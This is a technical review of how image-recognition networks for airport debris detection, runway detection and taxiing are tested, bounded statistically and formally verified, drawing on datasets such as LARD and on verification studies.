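A detector can work without a list of object classes by learning what clean pavement looks like and reporting everything else. In *Foreign Object Debris Detection for Airport Pavement Images*, Munyer, Brinkman and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress and rebuild 81,185 images of clean pavement. Because the network has only learned to rebuild clean pavement, it should rebuild debris such as a bolt poorly, and a large difference between the original and rebuilt images shows where the debris is.

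The network must rebuild pavement well but everything else badly. With too little compression, it reproduced the debris as well, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images disappeared. With too much, it couldn't reproduce the pavement either. The best version found 82.7% of the debris in 447 test patches filmed from a drone at 30 feet. Images from 60 feet had already lost too much detail.

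The results include no false-alarm rate, and all 447 patches contained labelled debris. The method sets a separate threshold for each patch, at the level that best divides the differences into large and small. It will find such a level on clean pavement too, so it needs a further check before it can report that a patch is empty. Each patch covers little more than a metre of pavement in each direction, so a runway 3,000 metres long and 45 metres wide needs about 80,000 of them. With one sweep a day, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one clean patch in 80,000 and still meet the FAA's limit of one false alarm a day.

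Shaffer, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft-Based Foreign Object Debris Detection on Airport Surfaces*, tested a similar approach for the FAA at two airports in New Jersey. Their system detected 96% of the items that the FAA specifies but did not meet the full specification. They list false alarms, processing time, low light and bad weather among the remaining problems. The detection rate was significantly higher when the drone's camera pointed straight down than when it was angled. This is a concern for cameras on aircraft, which see the runway ahead at a very shallow angle. A camera 3 metres above the ground views a point 100 metres away at less than 2 degrees.

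These detectors depend on training images that include every kind of clean pavement, rather than on a complete list of obstacles. Rubber marks, repairs, puddles and new paint all differ from the pavement in the training data, so any of them could set off a false alarm. At Atlantic City, Shaffer and colleagues trained the detector on images of the airport's own pavement before they put out the debris. An obstacle must also look different from the pavement to be detected, and a chunk of broken concrete may not.

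Published scores for detectors of unknown objects may leave out people, the obstacles that matter most. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) evaluates its detector on images of lost cargo, chosen to exclude people because they are a known class. That makes sense for a study of unknown objects, but an aircraft would also need a detector for people, and the two would need to be tested together.

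Obstacles can also be detected by distance instead of appearance. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) groups distance measurements into solid objects without classifying them. In its experiments, a descending air taxi stopped before an obstacle in its path, and landed normally when the obstacle was one metre further forward, out of its path. The guarantee that it will stop in time depends on a speed limit and on a model of which obstacles the sensor can detect. That model has to be validated for obstacles such as a thin cable or a soft, dark tarpaulin.

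### Making up for missing data

Developers can stage encounters that are too rare to wait for. At four an hour, 3,000 encounters take 750 hours, which is expensive but possible, while 3 million would take 750,000 hours. The results apply to real encounters only if the staged ones resemble them, but volunteers walk where the safety plan allows, mostly in daylight, and drivers know that an aircraft is coming. If the same ten volunteers are used 300 times each, the 3,000 encounters involve only ten people. If a detector fails on one person in 50 because of their clothing or build, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten volunteers is such a person.

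Synthetic images can supply far more variety. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Airport-FOD3S*, pasted debris between 1 and 30 centimetres long into airport scenes. They scaled each object to its real size at that point in the scene, blended its edges and adjusted its appearance to the light and weather. With these images, mean average precision over 15 classes rose from 80.9 to 83.5 for the YOLOv11 detector and from 74.4 to 80.3 for the older YOLOv8. They describe one dataset of field images and another of augmented images only, so it is unclear whether both scores come from real test images. If they don't, part of the gain could arise because pasted objects are easier to find. The failures they show include a metal rod pointing straight at the camera and a dark metal object at night.

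Training a detector on synthetic objects is fairly safe, because testing it on real ones will show whether the training helped. Using synthetic objects as test evidence requires proof that the detector misses synthetic and real objects equally often, and that proof requires the real examples that were missing. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% miss rate from a 2% one, a tester needs about 2,300 encounters with real objects and as many with synthetic ones.

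A developer can reweight training without new images by making errors on rare classes count more or by showing the rare images more often. To give commercial trucks the same weight as the other five types in the vehicle dataset, the training procedure would have to use each of the 83 truck images about 33 times. This can stop the network from ignoring trucks, but it assumes that those 83 images cover the ways a truck can look. It also trains the network as if trucks were much more common than they are, which tends to raise their scores and the number of false alarms, so the developer has to choose the threshold again. Reweighting also doesn't add trucks to the test set, and a detector that finds all ten trucks in a test set could still have a miss rate for trucks as high as 26%.

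Rare-event simulation is meant to reduce the number of encounters a test needs. Suppose low sun behind the obstacle occurs in one encounter in 1,000, and the detector misses half the obstacles in those encounters and none in others. The true miss rate is 5 in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 encounters would include about ten with low sun and five misses, which gives a very rough estimate. Engineers can instead put low sun in half of the simulated encounters and multiply each miss by the real probability of low sun divided by its probability in the simulation, which is 0.001 divided by 0.5, or 0.002. The roughly 2,500 misses then count as about 5, which again gives a rate of 5 in 10,000. The typical error falls from about 45% of the estimate to about 2%.

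The small error is misleading if the estimate of the real probability is wrong. If low sun occurs in one encounter in 200, the true miss rate is five times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. The simulated images also have to cause the same misses as real ones. *AIRHILT* (2025), a simulation testbed for aviation conflicts, includes vehicles that enter a runway after an instruction to hold is delayed or lost, and animals that nobody warned the crew about. Scenarios like these can show that a system fails in a particular situation. To calculate a miss rate from the failures, engineers would also need to know how often each situation occurs, and records of rare events are a poor basis for estimating that. An obstacle that nobody thought to put in the simulator has a simulated probability of zero, so weighting the results cannot account for it.

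## Operating conditions, training images and the differences between them

Runways are easier to specify than obstacles, because airports build them to standard shapes with standard markings. The camera position, surroundings, light and weather still vary. The operational design domain (ODD) sets limits on these conditions, and the developer has to show that the network works within them.

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from self-driving cars. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the car industry's definition covers a whole driving system, while EASA's covers only the machine-learning component inside a larger system. An ODD is narrower than the range of conditions an aircraft could meet, because nobody can list them all. The designers therefore have to keep the system from operating outside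 its ODD.

### Where the aircraft may be

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset from Airbus and French research institutes that comes with a written ODD. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, defined a "landing approach cone" by six values, three for the aircraft's position and three for the way it is pointing. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, revised the ranges:

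| Value | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 150 m to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the threshold |
| Angle of the path down to the runway | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Angle to the side of the centreline | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° | up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
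| Roll (wings tilted) | up to 10° | up to 30°, falling to 10° in the last 2.5 km |

The threshold is the line where the landing area starts, and the aiming point is 300 metres beyond it. Taken literally, the first cone extends to a point 150 metres past the threshold. At that point the start of the runway is behind the aircraft, but the same ODD requires the whole runway to be in view. LARD 2.0 avoids this conflict by stopping 280 metres before the threshold.

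The first cone also leaves out some real landings. In a 30-knot crosswind, an aircraft approaching at 130 knots has to point about 13 degrees away from the runway to stay on the centreline, which exceeds the cone's 10-degree yaw limit. Many airliners may land in such a wind. Ducoffe and colleagues state that videos of commercial landings are inside the cone by definition, but a video of a landing like this one would be outside it.

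Besides the cone, the first ODD has four conditions. The runway must have a "piano", the row of stripes across its start. The aircraft must be in the cone of only one runway, the whole runway must be visible, and the landing must take place in clear daylight. Cappi and colleagues explain that they limited the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced the images, could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. They did not consider this restriction critical, and a narrow ODD supported by data is safer than a broad one without it. Still, the restriction reverses the normal order, in which the aircraft's job determines the conditions and the developer then collects data for them.

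The restriction to a single runway excludes even more. According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, and LARD 2.0 includes them. Parallel runways create a problem at the edge of the cone, for example when two are 300 metres apart and an aircraft is approaching the left one. At 6 km, each cone extends three degrees, or 314 metres, to the side, so the aircraft is in both. At 5.7 km it leaves the right-hand runway's cone, although the picture has hardly changed. Bougacha and colleagues therefore added a margin, called the Extended ODD, for runways where a value is over its limit but less than twice the limit. The right-hand runway stays in this margin until the aircraft is about 2.9 km away.

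### From conditions to pixels

The network receives only pixels, so Cappi and colleagues translate an ODD defined by weather and angles into properties of images. They use geometry to work out where a runway can appear in the image and how large it can be, and they express weather as a range of brightness and contrast. The translation loses some information, since mist and a dirty lens can lower the contrast by the same amount.

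They also sort image features by how much each should matter to the network. A runway's four-sided shape, clear edges and main markings are essential. A control tower, parallel taxiways or tyre marks can support a detection, but the network must also work without them. The colour of the grass and the presence of mountains should have no effect. If analysis shows that the network relies on them, the developer should change the data or retrain the network. Cars and a central divider are evidence against a runway, because they suggest a motorway.

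The runway features a network can use depend on distance. A LARD 2.0 image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree field of view, so a runway 45 metres wide is only about 7 pixels across at 6 km. The "piano key" stripes at the runway threshold are invisible at that range, so the network has to rely on the runway's shape and surroundings.

### Completeness and representativeness

A developer who has written the ODD must show that the images match it. Cappi and colleagues use "completeness" to mean the extent to which a dataset covers the ODD. They call a dataset representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter has the specified distribution.

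Checking parameters one at a time can overlook missing combinations. Suppose half of all landings happen at night and half on wet runways. A dataset could match both proportions while showing only dry runways at night and only wet runways by day. It would then contain no images of wet runways at night, when lights reflect off the surface.

Covering every combination of operating conditions is impossible. Dividing each of the cone's six ranges into five steps gives 15,625 combinations. Four kinds of light and five kinds of weather raise this to 312,500, and the roughly 980 runways in LARD 2.0 raise it to 306 million. Covering every pair of values, such as each runway with each kind of weather, takes only about 5,000 well-chosen images. But some failures occur only when three or more conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet surface and a runway that points towards the sun.

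Completeness and representativeness also conflict. If 1% of landings take place in snow, a representative set of 10,000 images has 100 with snow, which may be too few for training or testing. Adding 2,000 more snow images makes the set more complete but less representative. LARD 2.0 samples aircraft positions evenly across each range, so positions near the edge of the cone are as common as those in the middle. Real aircraft mostly fly near the middle, so an average score on these images does not measure the failure rate of an average landing.

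The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project looked for practical ways to check both properties. It had two years, from May 2022, and €1.475 million in EU funding. The consortium's members were the safety consultancy Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The European Commission put EASA in charge of the contract (EASA, 2024). The project tested its methods on air traffic control speech, images of damaged aircraft and a collision-avoidance program for drones, but not on runway detection.

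In *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium lists more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and it describes the whole field as at "a low degree of maturity". An objective check is difficult mainly because it requires knowing how often each condition actually occurs. The consortium advises developers to combine several methods, some before training and some after, and to have experts judge the results.

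### How LARD and LARD 2.0 were made

Ducoffe and colleagues made all 14,433 training images with Google Earth Studio, which lays satellite photographs over a three-dimensional model of the ground. The images show 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,315 images, and 103 of them are frames from videos of real landings. Real images therefore make up 0.6% of the whole dataset.

Synthetic images take very little work to label. Someone records the geographic coordinates of a runway's four corners once, and software then uses the camera's position, direction and field of view to calculate where they appear in each image. In the real frames, people had to mark the corners by hand.

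Cappi and colleagues checked whether LARD matched its ODD partly by comparing the training and test sets, and found that runways had similar positions and shapes in both. But most of the images in both sets came from the same generator, so the sets could match even if both included images outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared the recorded positions and angles of 12,212 training images with the cone. Only 7,868 of the images, or 64%, were inside it. One possible reason is that Ducoffe and colleagues drew each value from a bell curve around the middle of its range. If six independent values each stay within their limits 93% of the time, all six do so only 65% of the time.

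For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. They rendered the same aircraft positions with five sources: three that use satellite photographs (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Thirty positions per runway and source should have given nearly 150,000 images. About 110,000 remained after they removed those with missing markings, distorted ground or a camera below the surface. All are synthetic and show clear daylight.

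The same coordinates can point to places several metres apart in different sources. An error of 5 metres is less than a pixel at 6 km but about 16 pixels at 280 metres. Bougacha and colleagues therefore took a picture from directly above the start of each runway in every source, and trained a separate detector to find the runway corners in these pictures. They used these corners to calculate coordinates for each source. People could review the pictures, but a mistake by this detector can still end up in the labels.

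### Benchmark results

Bougacha and colleagues trained one YOLOv8 detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on those runways plus the borderline ones in the Extended ODD. They tested both on airports that were in neither training set and measured average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. For the lenient score, a box is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The strict score, by the usual convention, is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

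| Runways used in training | Runways used in the test | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Inside the ODD | 0.967 | 0.697 |
| Inside the ODD | Inside and borderline | 0.908 | 0.650 |
| Inside and borderline | Inside the ODD | 0.870 | 0.627 |
| Inside and borderline | Inside and borderline | 0.967 | 0.694 |

The score dropped to 0.870 because the detector had learned to report borderline runways and the test counted these correct detections as false alarms, not because the detector missed runways. The score therefore depends partly on where the developer draws the boundary of the ODD.

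To reduce this effect, Bougacha and colleagues introduced a score that is calculated with whichever set of borderline runways gives the best result, selected after the detector has run. By definition, this score can't be lower than the ordinary score for runways inside the ODD. But they report 0.688 for the first detector, whose ordinary score is 0.697, so their calculation must differ from the definition in some way.

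The strict scores are much lower than the lenient ones because some boxes are only roughly right. When a runway is 7 pixels wide, a box that is one pixel too far to the side has an IoU of only 0.75. This may be accurate enough, because the detector is only the first of three steps. The system crops the image around the box, and a second network finds the corners needed to calculate position. The scores don't measure errors in these later steps.

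### Splitting the data by runway

Splitting similar images at random between training and test sets causes data leakage, which makes the test score too high, as with the runway-debris videos. LARD has about 450 training images of each runway. If a developer set aside a random fifth of them for testing, about 360 images of each runway would remain in the training set, and the network could score well by recognising the trees, buildings and taxiways around each runway.

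To avoid leakage between training and validation images, Dario and colleagues assigned each runway entirely to one group or the other. They used 22 runways for training and five for validation, the stage at which developers compare versions of a network. Some leakage may remain, because the two ends of one strip count as separate runways even though they share an airport. LARD's 16 training airports have two runways each on average, so a validation runway could easily be the other end of a training runway. The final test used 79 runways that were in neither group.

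Bougacha and colleagues divided the data by airport, with about half the airports in each set. Dividing by airport matters even more with five image sources, because the same view of a runway exists in up to five versions. If the Google Earth version were in the training set and the Bing Maps version in the test set, the test would be much too easy.

The lenient score of 0.967 is therefore good evidence that a detector can find runways at unfamiliar airports, at least in synthetic daylight images. It doesn't show how much performance drops at a new airport, since Bougacha and colleagues report no comparable score for familiar airports.

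### From synthetic to real images

As with synthetic debris, a score on synthetic runways is useful only if the network performs about as well on real ones. Ducoffe and colleagues designed the LARD dataset to test one change at a time. Most of its test images are synthetic, like the training images, but show new runways, so a lower score on them would come from the change of runway. Five of the training runways also appear in real images, and a lower score on those images would come from the change from synthetic to real.

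They published no results for either test, and five runways are too few for a reliable answer. If a detector made no mistakes on five runways, its failure rate on others could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it made none on all 38 runways with real images, the limit would be 7.6%. The real and synthetic images differ in camera position as well as realism. Most of the real frames come from cameras in the cockpit, where part of the aircraft can hide a corner of the runway, whereas the synthetic camera is on the nose. The videos have no record of the aircraft's position, so nobody can check whether the real frames are inside the cone.

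Dario and colleagues left the real frames out of their experiment because a detector trained only on synthetic images would have needed adapting to them first. Cappi and colleagues left open whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones.

Bougacha and colleagues measured how well a network trained on one kind of synthetic image performs on another. They trained 11 versions of a YOLOv11 detector on images from five sources: one version on each source, one on every set of four, and one on all five. The version trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, so it had probably learned the look of that simulator's runways. The versions trained only on Bing Maps or ArcGIS did fairly well on each other's images, which are similar, but less well on images from Google Earth and Flight Simulator.

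The version trained on all five sources had the best average, and those trained on four came close. This suggests that training on varied sources helps a network handle an unfamiliar one. The evidence is limited, though, because a network trained without Bing Maps was still trained on ArcGIS images, which may be similar. The five-source version may also have done better because it had several times as many training images as a single-source version. Real camera images could differ from all five sources in the same way, for instance in how they show glare or a wet surface.

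Neither of the two LARD papers reports results for night, rain or snow. Bougacha and colleagues plan to use the flight simulators for these conditions. Dario and colleagues prepared a simpler test by adding fog, noise, two kinds of blur and a change of brightness to the 2,212 synthetic test images, each at three strengths, which gives 33,180 altered images. These show how a detector reacts to a poorer image, but the added fog doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does, and the images still show only 79 runways. Changes in the scene itself can also have a large effect, as the background did in Kapoor and colleagues' drone simulations.

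### When the right answer changes

Fog, darkness and a new camera change how a runway looks, but it is still a runway and the correct bounding box is the same. Dario and colleagues call this kind of change a covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the content of the scene changes, for example when it includes a kind of object that was not in the training data. More varied training images can help with both kinds of shift.

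Training images don't help when a runway's status changes but its appearance doesn't. If an airport closes a runway for repairs, a network may still detect it correctly, but the aircraft must not land there. The airport may put a large cross on the surface, which a camera could see. Until the cross is in place, a notice to pilots may be the only sign of the closure, and the runway looks the same as it did the day before. A runtime check for unusual images would not detect the closure either.

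Repainted markings can cause position errors even when the network detects them correctly. Suppose an airport moves the threshold 150 metres along the runway and paints new markings. If the software still compares the detected markings with the old coordinates, its estimate of the aircraft's position will be wrong by up to 150 metres, which corresponds to about 8 metres of height on a normal 3-degree approach. A test set labelled from the old coordinates would also count the correct detection as an error. Bougacha and colleagues found that public runway coordinates are often wrong by a few metres, and by more where airports have repainted the markings. The solution is for the operator and the airport to keep the database and the notices up to date, rather than to change the network's training.

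### What a test score guarantees

For conditions that do match the test, statistics can limit how far the measured error rate is from the true one. If a test has n independent results, Hoeffding's inequality says that

P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted probability of being wrong, and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

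With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 independent images, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. But the network tends to succeed or fail on images of the same runway together. If the independent unit is the runway, the tester calculates an error rate for each runway and averages these rates. With 100 runways, the margin is then 13.6 points, however many images there are of each.

For the LARD 2.0 test set, the margin would be 0.6 points if its roughly 55,000 images were independent, but it is about 12 points if the independent units are its roughly 130 airports. The formula applies to simple averages, such as the share of runways that a detector misses, so it can't be applied directly to the average precision scores in the table.

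When a test has no errors, the rule of three gives a tighter limit on the error rate, about 3% for 100 runways. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any error rate. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.1 percentage points would require 1.8 million independent results.

Both methods assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in operation. Suppose a detector misses 1% of runways in a large test in clear daylight, and 5% of its real landings are in snow. If its miss rate in snow is q, its overall miss rate is

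0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × q

If a vision system fails on 1% of test images taken in daylight without snow, and 5% of the images it processes in operation show snow, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%, because the test contains no information about its failure rate in snow. Testing more daylight images would narrow the margin around the 1% but leave the failure rate in snow as uncertain as before. The developer has to test in snow or exclude snow from the operational design domain (ODD).

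### Bounds based on the complexity of the network

Some bounds add a term for the network's complexity to its error on the training data, because a network flexible enough to memorise its training images can score perfectly on them without having learned anything general. A classic measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples for which the network could reproduce every possible set of labels. If this dimension is d and there are n training images, the added term is roughly √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms.

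The bound is useless for modern networks. The dimension d is usually at least about as large as the number of weights, and even a small detector has around two million weights. With the n = 6,410 images that Dario and colleagues used for training, √(d/n) is about 18, so the bound only limits the error rate to below 1,800%. Reducing this term to one percentage point would take 20 billion independent images. The bound is so loose because it must hold for the worst network that training could produce, including one that has memorised every training image.

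Researchers have found tighter bounds on the error rate. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) explains that the PAC-Bayes approach treats the trained network as a random draw from a distribution of networks. The bound is smaller when this distribution stays close to one chosen in advance. Researchers obtained the first "non-vacuous" bounds for neural networks by using knowledge of how training works to choose that initial distribution. "Non-vacuous" only means that the bound is below 100%, which is still far from the error rates that aviation needs.

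The MLEAP project tried several bounds on its own examples. According to the executive summary of the *MLEAP Final report*, they were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights gave better values for networks that generalised worse. The MLEAP Consortium also states that the amount of data should always exceed the number of weights, a rule that the runway detectors described here would fail by a wide margin.

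They recommend supplementing the bounds with other evidence, such as simulations of different conditions and an expert review of the last 5% or 1% of errors. They also warn that the bounds depend on strong assumptions about how representative the data are, which real data do not meet.

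## Mathematical proof that small image changes leave the output unchanged

A test covers only the images that the tester runs. A mathematical proof can cover every image within a certain range, including huge numbers of images that no camera has ever taken. Researchers mostly try to prove local robustness, which means that every image within a stated distance of a given image gets the same class. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a network is locally robust at an image x if

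class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

where ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

Suppose an image is 32 by 32 pixels and ε is 0.05. Digital images usually store brightness in 255 steps, so each pixel can take about 25 values within that limit, and the number of possible images has more than 1,400 digits. Nobody can test them all, but a program called a verifier can analyze the whole set at once.

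### How a verifier works

As a very small example, take an image of two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and a network with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

Replacing negative values with zero is called a ReLU, and most networks do it in every layer. The network outputs "vehicle" if the score is above 0.1. Here h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.3, so the score is 0.6 and the output is "vehicle".

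Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1. The first pixel is then between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The verifier calculates the range of each neuron, which is 0.7 to 1.1 for h₁ and 0.1 to 0.5 for h₂. The score can't be lower than 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the network classifies every image in the set as "vehicle".

If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the range of h₁ grows to 0.5 to 1.3 and the range of h₂ to 0 to 0.7. These ranges give a lower bound of −0.2 on the score, but no allowed image reaches it, because the first pixel would have to be 0.4 to minimize h₁ and 0.8 to maximize h₂.

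Verifiers can avoid this problem by tracking how each neuron depends on the pixels. Within these limits, h₂ is never above the straight line 0.875 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Subtracting this line from h₁ shows that the score is at least 0.125x₁ + 1.875x₂ − 0.0875. The lowest value of this expression is 0.15, which is enough for a proof.

They can also split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.5. If the pixels can change by 0.3, a search finds the counterexample x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, where both neurons equal 0.6 and the score is zero.

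Splitting gives exact answers, but each neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, limits this growth by calculating straight-line bounds first and splitting only the cases that the bounds do not resolve. If a verifier runs out of time, it produces neither a proof nor a counterexample.

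### The Airbus runway-object classifier

In the 2024 study *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, researchers from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus applied the verifier Marabou to a prototype network that sorts images into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and negative (no object). They cut grey-scale squares of 224 by 224 pixels from taxiing videos in Airbus's 400-flight collection, centred each on an object if there was one, and shrank them to 32 by 32.

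The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%. Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product. The network only classifies objects, so something else has to find them first, and the proofs don't cover that step.

The researchers checked three changes to the correctly classified images. Noise changes every pixel independently by up to ε. Brightness adds the same amount to every pixel. Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey by the same factor. For brightness, they gave the network one extra input that is added to every pixel, so the verifier had only one unknown.

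| Change | Images | Proven | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 90% | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

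The brightness and noise rows leave out 48 images for which the analysis ran out of time. The limit was 80 hours per image.

The study concludes that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, and describes this as somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is unpredictable. But the comparison is uneven because a brightness change is a single number, while noise is 1,024 numbers that the verifier can set to the most harmful combination. Random sensor noise would almost never produce that combination, so the 325 counterexamples don't mean that the network would misclassify 30% of slightly noisy images. The brightness result is also weaker than it looks, because the formula can raise a pixel from 0.8 to 1.3, whereas an overexposed pixel in a real camera stops at 1 and the detail is lost.

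Five noise levels and six brightness levels, counting zero, give 29 combinations to check for each image, excluding the one with no change. The researchers needed fewer checks because a proof for a large change also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small change also counts for every larger one. Their algorithm starts with the strongest noise and no brightness change. If it finds a counterexample, it moves to the next weaker noise level. If it finds a proof, it moves to the next larger brightness change. Each result settles all remaining combinations at that noise or brightness level, so about ten checks are enough unless some time out.

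The verifier ran 13,231 noise and brightness queries, and the algorithm deduced the other 59% of the answers. For contrast changes, a binary search over nine levels needed 3,915 queries and deduced 62% of the answers. Deducing answers saves a lot of computing time but doesn't make any single query easier, so it doesn't solve the problem of larger networks.

### Detectors and larger networks

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues extended these proofs to a small network that draws a box around a runway. They used 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, each 256 by 256 pixels. The verifier calculates a range for each of the box's four coordinates, then finds the lowest IoU with the true box that these ranges allow. Since IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position, the lowest IoU is always at the ends of the ranges.

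With noise of up to 0.0004, about a tenth of one brightness step, they proved that the IoU stays at 0.5 or higher for 97% of the boxes. A simpler calculation, which bounded each part of the IoU formula separately, proved this for only 25%. With noise of up to 0.0008, the better method certified only 28%. For brightness changes, it certified 94% of the boxes at about one step and 67% at two. The boxes were least stable when the runway was far away.

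Cohen and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones by Kouvaros and colleagues for a landing system's second network, which finds corners. In the earlier work, all the test cases were provably stable only for noise up to 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the smaller of the two networks' noise limits for the whole system, but call this combination naive. It ignores that noise can move the first network's box, which changes the image the second network receives by much more than the noise does.

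*ROSAR* (2024), which deals with sonar images, defines YOLOX, a full object detector, as robust if noise does not push a box's confidence below the threshold or change its class. Meeting this definition would rule out new misses, but would still allow new false alarms and changes in the box's position. *ROSAR* describes verifying detectors of practical size as infeasible in most cases.

Researchers have since tried to verify larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of the tasks for that classifier change only a single pixel. The competition's YOLO detector is a reduced version that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. Its two vision transformers, a newer type of network, have only two or three layers and classify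 about 60% of unaltered images correctly. All of these networks were still on the list in 2026. Teams can try to verify any listed network, but its listing does not show that they have succeeded.

An aviation authority would also need a reason to trust the verifier. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The 2026 runner-up was a verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. One solution is a verifier that writes out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it, and the Airbus study plans to use a version of Marabou that does this. Rounding is another problem. As Ladner and colleagues explain, many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an output very close to a class boundary may differ from one computer to another.

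### What a local proof leaves out

Most of the changes that matter at an airport are not small pixel changes. A shadow can darken half a truck by 0.3, six times the 0.05 limit. Fog can change every pixel by a different amount, and an image of an unfamiliar type of vehicle is not a small change from any image in the data.

A larger ε doesn't solve this. Suppose a truck's pixels are 0.6 and the pavement around it is 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the set includes an image in which every pixel is 0.5, so no truck is visible. To count as robust, a network would have to report a vehicle in that image, which would be wrong.

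Local robustness does not show that the original answer is correct. For example, a network that outputs "negative" for every image is perfectly robust. The Airbus researchers therefore checked only images that the network had classified correctly, but images can't be selected this way during taxiing because they have no labels. The network was both correct and provably stable under noise of 0.05 on only 18% of all 1,342 test images.

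The proofs also leave gaps between images. When an aircraft taxis a metre closer to that truck, the truck's edge may move by one pixel. The pixel it moves onto changes from 0.4 to 0.6, which is four times the allowed change, so a proof for one video frame usually doesn't cover the next. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA and the FAA want evidence of stable behaviour across the whole ODD. They point out that the computation needed by Reluplex, an early exact verifier, grew exponentially with network size, which limited it to small regions around individual inputs. The share of test images with a proof is therefore a test result, with the same statistical margins as any other.

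### Proofs for camera movement and light

Developers can instead verify that the output stays the same under a physical change, such as the camera turning by one degree. The turn can change many pixels by a large amount, but only in ways the geometry allows. The verifier therefore has far fewer images to cover than if every pixel could change that much independently.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, did this for the position and angle of a camera. They work at the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation and at Safe Intelligence. If a scene is flat, a single matrix gives the position of every point in the new view:

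H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

K describes the camera, R its rotation, and t its movement. The vector n is perpendicular to the flat surface, and d is the distance to that surface.

As the camera turns, the value of each pixel follows a curve. Durand and colleagues calculate the curve at a number of angles and use a limit L on how fast it can change:

|f(κ) − f(κ₀)| ≤ L × |κ − κ₀|

Here f is the pixel's value and κ is the camera angle. If the value changes by at most 0.2 per degree and the calculated points are 0.1 degrees apart, the value at any angle between them is within 0.01 of the value at the nearest point. This limit makes it possible to draw straight lines that are certain to lie above and below the curve. The verifier then carries these lines through the network, much as in the two-neuron example.

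The verifier was tested on a small classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. It certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. If an image 32 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, one degree is only about half a pixel. The network had not been trained to be robust, so a better one may be possible, but these results are far from what a landing system would need. Larger rotations are harder to certify. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the certified share fell from 76% for rotations of up to one degree to 25% for five degrees and zero for ten.

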